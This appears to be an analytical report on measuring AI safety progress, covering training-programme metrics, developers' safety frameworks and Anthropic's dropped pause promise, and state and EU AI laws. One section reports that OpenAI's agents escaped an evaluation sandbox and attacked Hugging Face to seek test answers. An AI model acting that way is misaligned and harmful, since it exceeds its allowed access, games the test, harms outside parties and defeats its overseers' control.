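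80,000 Hours came to believe that some career plan changes were worth over 100 times as much as others, which made a simple count misleading. Suppose one year brings ten changes worth 1 point each and one worth 100, and the next brings 30 worth 1 point each. The count rises from 11 to 30, but the total value falls from 110 to 30. The charity therefore began weighting each change by its estimated value, and called the result impact-adjusted plan changes. It later tried a finer unit, roughly the number of extra years of valuable work a change would produce, discounted for delay.

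These estimates took hundreds of hours, and they varied between staff members and over time for the same person. Most of the evidence came from interviews in which people told 80,000 Hours' own employees how much it had helped them, and the charity could not publish the case studies. It now weighs several kinds of evidence instead of relying on one number. One simpler kind is a count of people in its 2022 survey who had taken a different job or course and had at least a 30% chance of not doing so without the charity. There were 266 of them, and if that chance was exactly 30% for each, the charity caused about 80 of the changes.

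Internal analysis of this kind can still change decisions. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reports that it cut spending on paid online advertising and YouTube sponsorships after studying their impact.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned models that use a different unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability on a topic of standard relevance. The models count a student's year, a less relevant topic or work in the distant future as less. They gave these estimates for three programmes aimed at machine learning professionals:

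| Programme | Cost | Extra QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize contest | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social looks about 75 times as cost-effective as the contest, mainly because it cost little. If a new researcher contributes ten QARYs, the social's 150 QARYs would equal the contribution of 15 new researchers. The effect could also be tiny changes to many guests' careers, which nobody can observe. The Center presented the models as a starting point for discussion and warned against quoting the numbers out of context.

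A simpler calculation shows which assumption matters most. AI Safety Camp, a low-cost programme for newcomers, paid for an outside evaluation, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. In reply to a reader, one of the evaluators took a cost of $30,000 per new researcher and assumed that each would do ten quality-adjusted years of work. A million dollars then buys 33 researchers and 333 QARYs. The evaluators also warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested and might not have needed it. The table shows what happens if it only brought them into the field a year sooner, and if there are only four years left in which research can help:

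| What the camp changed | Ten useful years left | Four useful years left |
|---|---|---|
| The person would never have entered | 333 QARYs per $1 million | 133 |
| The person entered a year sooner | 33 | 33 |

Leading someone to become a researcher is worth ten times as much as helping a future researcher start sooner if they have a long career ahead, but only four times as much if they have four years left. The smaller gap gives some support to Kidd's emphasis on speed. In both cases, the value depends mostly on what the person would have done otherwise, which none of the 17 programmes has measured against a comparison group.

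### Work at AI developers

Alumni figures also count jobs that some people in the field consider harmful alongside jobs that nearly everyone in it approves of. In MATS's 2024 survey, only one of the 72 respondents reported working on AI capabilities, which means making models more powerful. Two more reported this too late to be included in the statistics. Of the three, one was on Anthropic's pretraining team, another combined pretraining with alignment there, and the third was at a startup incubator. Clay's quick estimate was that about 4.5% of the nine fellowships' alumni worked at leading developers outside the safety teams.

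Those percentages are low, but they don't cover the larger dispute about the safety teams themselves. People on these teams can study models before release and persuade colleagues to use a new method, whereas outside researchers often fail to get their methods used. But the teams' work can also improve the product and speed up AI progress. Kidd says the field still disagrees about whether RLHF did more good than harm. Zhang and colleagues had the same worry about a $40,000 grant for research on steering language models, since making a model easier to steer also makes it easier to sell. They thought the fund had made the right decision on balance, but said its managers often found such cases hard.

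As with grants, a few harmful placements can outweigh many good ones, so funders should at least ask for separate counts of placements in independent groups, governments, developers' safety teams and developers' other teams.

Some people plan to work on capabilities first and move to safety once they have the skills. In the discussion on *Agrippa's Shortform*, one argument was that a career split evenly between the two is much better than not working on AI at all. An objection was that nobody knows how many people ever move to safety. Alumni surveys that follow the same people for several years could measure this.

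Developers have begun to train safety researchers themselves. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, over 65% of whom have published work from the programme, and OpenAI (2026) started a pilot fellowship in September. If a developer would have trained its recruits anyway, a donor who pays for their training mostly saves the company money. Donors probably add more by training people for governments and independent testing groups.

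### Jobs, mentors and time

A placement adds a researcher only if the job would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone worse. Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 alumni get jobs in the field, and 50 of them would have done so without it, leaving 30 who got jobs because of the programme. If employers could have filled half of those 30 jobs with equally good people, the programme has added 15 researchers. Surveys of alumni can help estimate how many would have found jobs anyway, but only employers can help estimate how many of the jobs they could have filled equally well. Thomas-Walters found evidence of this second kind at only one organisation, 80,000 Hours, which identified 15 cases where its headhunters had led an employer to hire somebody it wasn't otherwise considering.

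The second subtraction may be large, because the field has many trainees for its size. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek expects research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Kidd estimates that the whole field has the equivalent of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff. The 2026 graduates would therefore equal at least half of the existing workforce and possibly exceed it, though some will have done two fellowships and others already have jobs.

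Organisations are still short of people, mostly senior ones. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, and concluded that a lack of experienced researchers to supervise juniors was holding organisations back. A programme could therefore do more good by producing ten people able to lead a team than 100 who need to join one. This makes the founding of Apollo and Timaeus a more encouraging milestone than the 80% placement rate, since both groups created jobs for others.

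Each extra researcher also tends to add less than the one before, as a reader of *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* pointed out. The reader suggested assuming that each doubling of the field's effort lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed amount. If that amount is one percentage point, growing from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 lowers the risk by ten in a million per added researcher, while growing from 2,000 to 4,000 lowers it by only five in a million.

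Training also takes time that the field may not have. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible that companies will develop human-level AI by 2030. Kidd says that MATS's most important results, such as new organisations and senior appointments, typically take six to 18 months after the programme ends. Fellows who finished in August 2026 should therefore produce these results by early 2028, which leaves some time to act on them. A student who first hears of AI safety in 2026 and needs three more years of study has much less time. Kidd also cites this delay as a reason not to wait for a trial, but a study of people who applied in 2023 or 2024 could measure their results today.

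### When AI does more of the research

The people MATS interviewed said automation was raising the standard human researchers have to meet. To see why, suppose a project takes ten days: eight to write code and run experiments, and two to decide what to test and check the results. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 days, so someone good at the second part can finish about 3.6 times as many projects. An assistant who could only run experiments used to save up to eight days per project and now saves less than one.

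Automation may give supervisors time to take on more juniors, or supervisors may give junior work to AI agents and hire fewer people. The interviews suggest that, so far, hiring is getting harder. If junior researchers learn judgement mainly by doing routine work under supervision, automating that work could also reduce the supply of senior people, whom the field already lacks.

For a funder, this makes a job in AI safety a less stable milestone than it was in 2024. The Center for AI Safety's models assign a standard value to a research year, but the example implies that the year could be worth several times more, or almost nothing, depending on which part of the work the person does. A better milestone for a 2026 cohort would be the number of alumni who, 18 months later, are leading a project that another organisation uses, compared with the number among applicants the programme narrowly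 rejected.

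## Developers' safety frameworks as milestones

Research and training lower the risk mainly by changing what AI developers do. Outsiders can see little of that, but they can read a developer's frontier safety framework, which is its public policy on testing its most advanced models for severe risks and responding to the results. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Eleven other developers have since published their own.

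A developer can promise to write a safety framework, publish it, put adequate measures in it, comply with it, and hold a model back when complying is expensive. People who count frameworks as progress often treat these five separate events as one. Anyone can check the first two, but the risk depends mostly on the last three.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks center on a promise that the developer will have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of ability, or threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. The developer tests new models to see whether they have reached a threshold. Testers have to draw out everything a model can do, because a determined attacker may find abilities that a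 hurried test missed.

Security safeguards protect a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from the model, for example with classifiers that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. If these aren't ready in time, the developer may have promised to delay the model's release or stop developing it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts how many of the twelve frameworks contain each element:

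| Element | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating it | 12 |

Six frameworks have conditions for halting both deployment and development, five have conditions for only one of these, and Cohere's has neither. These counts are generous because METR recorded only whether an element was present. For example, xAI gets credit for thresholds that it "may utilize".

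### From promise to publication

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM summarised its existing AI governance instead, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The count was still twelve in March 2026, when Williams and Freund last updated *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the research centre GovAI.

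A 60% success rate is respectable for a promise with no penalty for breaking it, but Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, neither signed it nor published a safety framework. Both release models that anyone can download, and a developer can't add safeguards to a copy that is already on someone else's computer.

The Seoul summit also could have prompted at most nine of the twelve frameworks, because Anthropic published its own eight months earlier and, by its account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months. Laws in California and the European Union now require frameworks from some developers, so a new one will be weaker evidence of a company's willingness to act than the early ones were.

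### Grading the contents

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve for the rating group SaferAI. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the developer states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths from a biological weapon. Scores for each criterion run from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary treatment, and "we may consider" earns less than "we will". The overall score gives equal weight to four groups of criteria:

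| Developer | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
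| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The median score is 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, so most developers could improve a lot by copying one another. The SaferAI ratings in the CeSIA essay are slightly higher. The gap is widest in governance, where the best scores combined would give 75% and the median is 20%. Seven developers scored zero for internal audit. No developer reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable test.

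Low scores partly reflect the demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. The scores also measure what developers write rather than what they do, so a developer that promises a lot and delivers little will outscore a careful one with a terse framework. A developer can get credit for setting a threshold even if it is too high to catch anything. If a funder made these scores a target, Goodhart's law would apply, because the easiest way to raise them is to write more promises.

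The choice of what to measure also affects the ranking. SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a site that rates companies on their wider safety practices, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and discloses this conflict of interest.

xAI shows how far conduct can depart from a document. Stelling and colleagues report that it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results. xAI had also put specific thresholds in a draft framework. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final version, published in August, left the thresholds out.

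### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has the longest history. The 2023 version sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), defining ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and leaving the stricter levels for later. In it, Anthropic also promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

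Most of the evidence on compliance comes from Anthropic itself. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses it found in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, changed some tests without updating the policy, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, and failed to design one set of tests around the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six.

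Anthropic made its biggest practical change in May 2025, when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers to block help with biological and chemical weapons. That same month, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding more kinds of insider threat. A funder tracking compliance would have recorded that Anthropic met a standard it had just made slightly easier to meet.

A similar change followed in February 2026. On the 10th, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold of fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that the threshold was getting harder to rule out and that doing so required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy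 dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

Version 3.0 also removed the promise to pause. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) set out the theory of change behind the original policy and gave a verdict on each part:

| What Anthropic had hoped | Its verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching models | Worked: it built better classifiers and activated ASL-3 |
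| Other developers would adopt similar policies, which might become standards or laws | Worked: OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and some governments now require frameworks |
| Reaching a threshold would produce evidence that persuaded other companies and governments to act | Mostly failed: nobody could say for certain whether models had crossed the thresholds |
| Governments would help with the hardest safeguards by the time they were needed | Failed so far: federal policy moved towards competitiveness and growth |

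Efforts to test for biological risk illustrate why the thresholds persuaded so few people. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

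Self-assessments like this are rare and useful, although Anthropic is judging its own policy. The second verdict is easy to check, but the first relies on Anthropic's claim that it would have built weaker safeguards without the policy.

### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic's main defence is that the danger depends on every developer. It argues that if one careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore split its old commitments. It will maintain some safeguards, such as ASL-3, whatever its rivals do, while others, such as security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, became recommendations for the whole industry. If Anthropic's argument is right, a pause by one company could raise the risk, so a funder can't assume that every pause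 is a success.

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to overlook danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who set out the idea of hits-based giving at Open Philanthropy, led Anthropic's revision of the policy.

Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists public goals, and Anthropic grades itself on them. The Risk Reports cover the overall danger from its models and come out every three to six months. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only in certain circumstances.

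Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the revision but came to see it more favourably. They already thought a pause unlikely, and they reason that Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use its escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last. The escape clause dates from the original 2023 version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The 2024 version let it do so if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

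They still have serious concerns. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, whereas a Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable and justifies releasing the model anyway will attract much less attention. Other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic could also have made modest but firm promises, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

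Mowshowitz agrees that dropping the promise openly was better than quietly breaking it later, but he objects that people had relied on it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher and one of Timaeus's first backers, had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that the sceptic evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the lines were clear, not that they would never move. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable, but that Anthropic should still face consequences for abandoning it.

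The critics seem right that Anthropic's staff made the promise sound firm, but Williams and Freund also seem right that the text made it conditional, as anyone who read the 2024 version closely could have seen. A funder who had counted it as a firm commitment would have been relying on what employees said.

Mowshowitz also points out that this affects testing groups such as METR and Apollo, whose tests many people valued because a bad result was supposed to trigger a promised response. If the developer can now choose how to respond, the tests can still inform people, but a funder has less reason to expect them to stop a dangerous release.

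### After the revision

Anthropic has revised the policy several more times. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best, and it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, the power to request outside reviews. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, also contains a narrower promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic would then delay until it could make a strong case that the catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. This clause may seldom apply, because the leading developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

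The Roadmap has produced some checkable milestones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of having, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons classifiers that did at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. It had "moderate confidence" of success, and marked the goal complete in October. This milestone had a date, a comparison and a rough forecast, but Anthropic itself decided whether it had been met. Earlier in the year the company had completed a goal to launch ambitious security projects, but launching them is little evidence of whether they will work.

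In August, Anthropic disclosed in a Risk Report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The disclosure counts in favour of the reports, since outsiders could hardly have discovered the problem themselves, but it also means that a safeguard Anthropic counted among its successes had failed to cover a large number of exchanges.

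Outside reviewers have also disagreed with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold by then. Anthropic could redact confidential details from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

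By November, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Under version 3.4, meeting that threshold calls for security projects, detailed logging of its AI development and outside review, but not a pause.

### A delay without a promise

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nonetheless announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Anthropic also promised a two-week wait after it finishes training a model more capable than any before it, during which the model may not help with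 research on making its successors better.

According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic delayed training to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, not because of a security incident. The 2023 policy was meant to enforce these kinds of safeguard.

The announcement surprised some close observers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock market filing from October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Earlier in the year, Mowshowitz had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost. Whether six weeks qualifies is debatable. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped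 on the news. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do much damage.

An invented example shows why cost is important. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer would accept serious losses for the sake of safety:

- Publishing a framework is cheap. If a developer of this kind has a 95% chance of publishing one and any other developer has an 80% chance, publication should raise the funder's estimate only to 34%.
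- A six-week delay is better evidence. If the chances are 60% and 30%, the estimate should rise to 46%.
- A year's delay while rivals released better models would be far more convincing. If the chances are 20% and 1%, the estimate should rise to 90%.

The delay is also weak evidence that frameworks change what developers do, because it came nine months after Anthropic stopped promising to pause. The policy may have shaped the company's habits, or its leaders may have become more worried. Other developers have not obviously followed. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a large advance in its Gemini models.

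### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with access like that of employees.

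Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

All six companies already have frameworks, so the accord's main contribution could be the independent oversight that Stelling and colleagues found so weak. The deadlines are precise, and anyone should be able to tell whether a company has named an auditor. But hiring an auditor, like publishing a framework, is only a first step. The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the standards are ready, and an auditor can do little without access to unreleased models and the freedom to publish criticism.

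### What a funder could claim

Suppose a funder had supported work on frameworks since 2023. What it could fairly tell its donors would have changed several times:

| Date | Event | Fair claim | Claim that went too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework | A nonprofit's idea has become company policy | Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind |
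| May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments | Many developers will promise a framework in public | They will all publish one |
| May 2025 | Anthropic activates ASL-3 | A framework has contributed to stronger safeguards on real models | Those safeguards cover every use |
| December 2025 | METR counts twelve frameworks | Most of the companies that promised one have published it | The frameworks are adequate |
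| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | The existing safeguards remain | Frameworks will stop a dangerous model |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next models | A leading developer will accept a delay of some weeks | Its framework made it do so |
| December 2026 | Six companies agree to hire auditors | Outside auditing has a deadline | Auditors are checking the companies' safety |

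Credit for these events is hard to divide. METR has a strong claim to the original idea, and Anthropic to the first working example. Governments organised the Seoul summit, where companies made their promises in public. Amodei gives some credit to job candidates. When new recruits say they joined because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff would have spread some of these practices without any grants.

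METR's supporters could reasonably claim that frameworks arrived sooner and were more alike than they would have been without METR. We can only guess how much sooner, because nobody can observe what would have happened if METR had not proposed them in 2023.

SaferAI's work for G42 is easier to trace. G42 had signed the Seoul commitments, so it might well have published a framework without SaferAI's help, though perhaps a different one. Its framework scored 24% on SaferAI's own scale, against a median of 18%. If G42 would otherwise have written a median framework, SaferAI's help raised its score by six percentage points.

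## Enacted AI policy and its distance from reduced risk

A developer can drop its own promises, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it can't repeal a law. This makes new laws attractive milestones for funders of AI policy. Passage, however, is only the third of seven steps between a policy brief and a lower risk:

| Step | What outsiders can check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal: experts or campaigners publish a brief | The text | Nobody with power takes it up |
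| Bill: a lawmaker turns it into legal language | Each version of the bill | Dilution, as lobbyists get the strongest duties removed |
| Enactment | The vote and the signature | A veto, or a start date years away |
| Rules and staff: an agency works out the details and hires people | Published rules, budgets and job adverts | Delay, or an agency without technical skill |
| Compliance: companies do what the text requires | Public documents, but not confidential reports | Weak enforcement, paper compliance, or companies deciding that the law doesn't apply to them |
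| Changed conduct: companies behave differently because of the law | Inspections, and comparisons with companies outside the law | The activity moves elsewhere, or the companies would have changed anyway |
| Conduct that matters: the change makes a catastrophe less likely | Very little | The law covers the wrong models, risks or moments |

Repeal can undo any step from enactment onwards, and so can a court or a higher level of government.

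### How California's law shrank

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has gone further along this chain than any other American law on frontier AI. It began as a replacement for a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, SB 1047 would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, undergo yearly outside audits, and have a way to shut their models down.

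Newsom then convened a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. In July 2025 state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, announced amendments to SB 53 that drew on the group's report, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A funder can check this kind of influence by comparing the report with the amended bill. The group's recommendations included third-party assessments, and an analysis for the California State Assembly shows that the bill at that stage would have required developers to undergo annual audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols.

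The final law has no such audits. Lawmakers weakened it after lobbying by the tech industry, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). Late amendments also narrowed which employees the law protects as whistleblowers (Winshell, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025).

The surviving provisions mostly require disclosure. Large developers (those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. According to a later analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standard. Developers only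 had to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks, which the bill defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore comply by publishing and following a poor framework.

The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can seek it. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and far less for the leading companies. The milestone "California passes a law on frontier AI" would have been met whether the state enacted SB 1047, the mid-2025 draft or the much weaker final text.

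### An incident outside the law

The first big test of SB 53 came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their sandbox to the outside, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack.

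At a state assembly hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause a catastrophe, and some kinds of deceptive behaviour by models, but it excludes behaviour during certain evaluations. California had enacted the law, brought it into force and given an agency the job of receiving reports, but because of this exclusion the hack did not have to be reported. The exclusion is a weakness because an unreleased model with its safeguards off can be more dangerous than the version customers use.

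The public knows about the hack because Hugging Face detected it and OpenAI chose to explain it. OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. A funder that counts the investigation as a success for outside auditing should therefore note that the auditors had little power to make demands.

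Compliance with the rest of SB 53 is hard to judge from outside. Incident reports go to the state, and the public will get only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the summaries to omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly committee that held the hearing and can presumably find out more than most people, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

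Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards on models with a high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said the model had reached that risk level and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had since clarified what it meant.

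Before 2026, this dispute would have been about a voluntary document. Under SB 53 it is about a possible breach of the law, which is an improvement. But if ambiguous wording is a good defence, the law also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, so the documents could become worse even though they are now binding.

California is building some capacity to settle such questions. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Hirst and Hossain) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Bonta has also announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack. Other states have acted without a frontier AI law of their own. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter about the hack on behalf of several states. Funders could easily credit SB 53 with enforcement that would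 have happened under older laws.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same main parts as California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists these parts as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in revenue will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The New York law was also weakened after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The legislature's version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut that maximum fine to $1 million.

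Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, three years after California's lawmakers considered and dropped the same idea. A funder that expects transformative AI by 2030 should value an audit requirement that starts in 2028 much less than one that starts now, though each would add one to a count of laws passed.

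### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has much larger penalties, but its duties for general-purpose AI models have arrived in stages:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes a code of practice explaining how to comply, more than two months late |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply to new models |
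| 2 August 2026 | The Commission, acting through its AI Office, gains the power to enforce them |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply |

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce any "systemic" risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

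During the first year of developers' legal duties under the Act, the Commission couldn't fine them for noncompliance. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, and Meta refused in July 2025. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how developers behave, because companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. A developer changing a model after questions from the AI Office would be better evidence, but the office has had its full powers for only four months.

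In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying another part of the Act, its rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The duties for general-purpose models also apply mainly to models that companies offer in the EU. A developer could use a dangerous model in its own offices in California without offering it to European customers, and an accident there might harm Europeans as much as anyone else.

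### When a policy doesn't last

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it told companies to notify the government when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. This was close to what many people in AI safety had been asking for. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule on the reports in September 2024 but never finished it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

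An executive order needs no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly and the next president can cancel it just as quickly. A funder who had valued Biden's order as ten years of reporting would have got about an eighth of that, even if every company had complied from the first day. Some of the order's effects outlasted it. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up just after Biden signed the order, survived under a new name, and SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations to define a frontier model.

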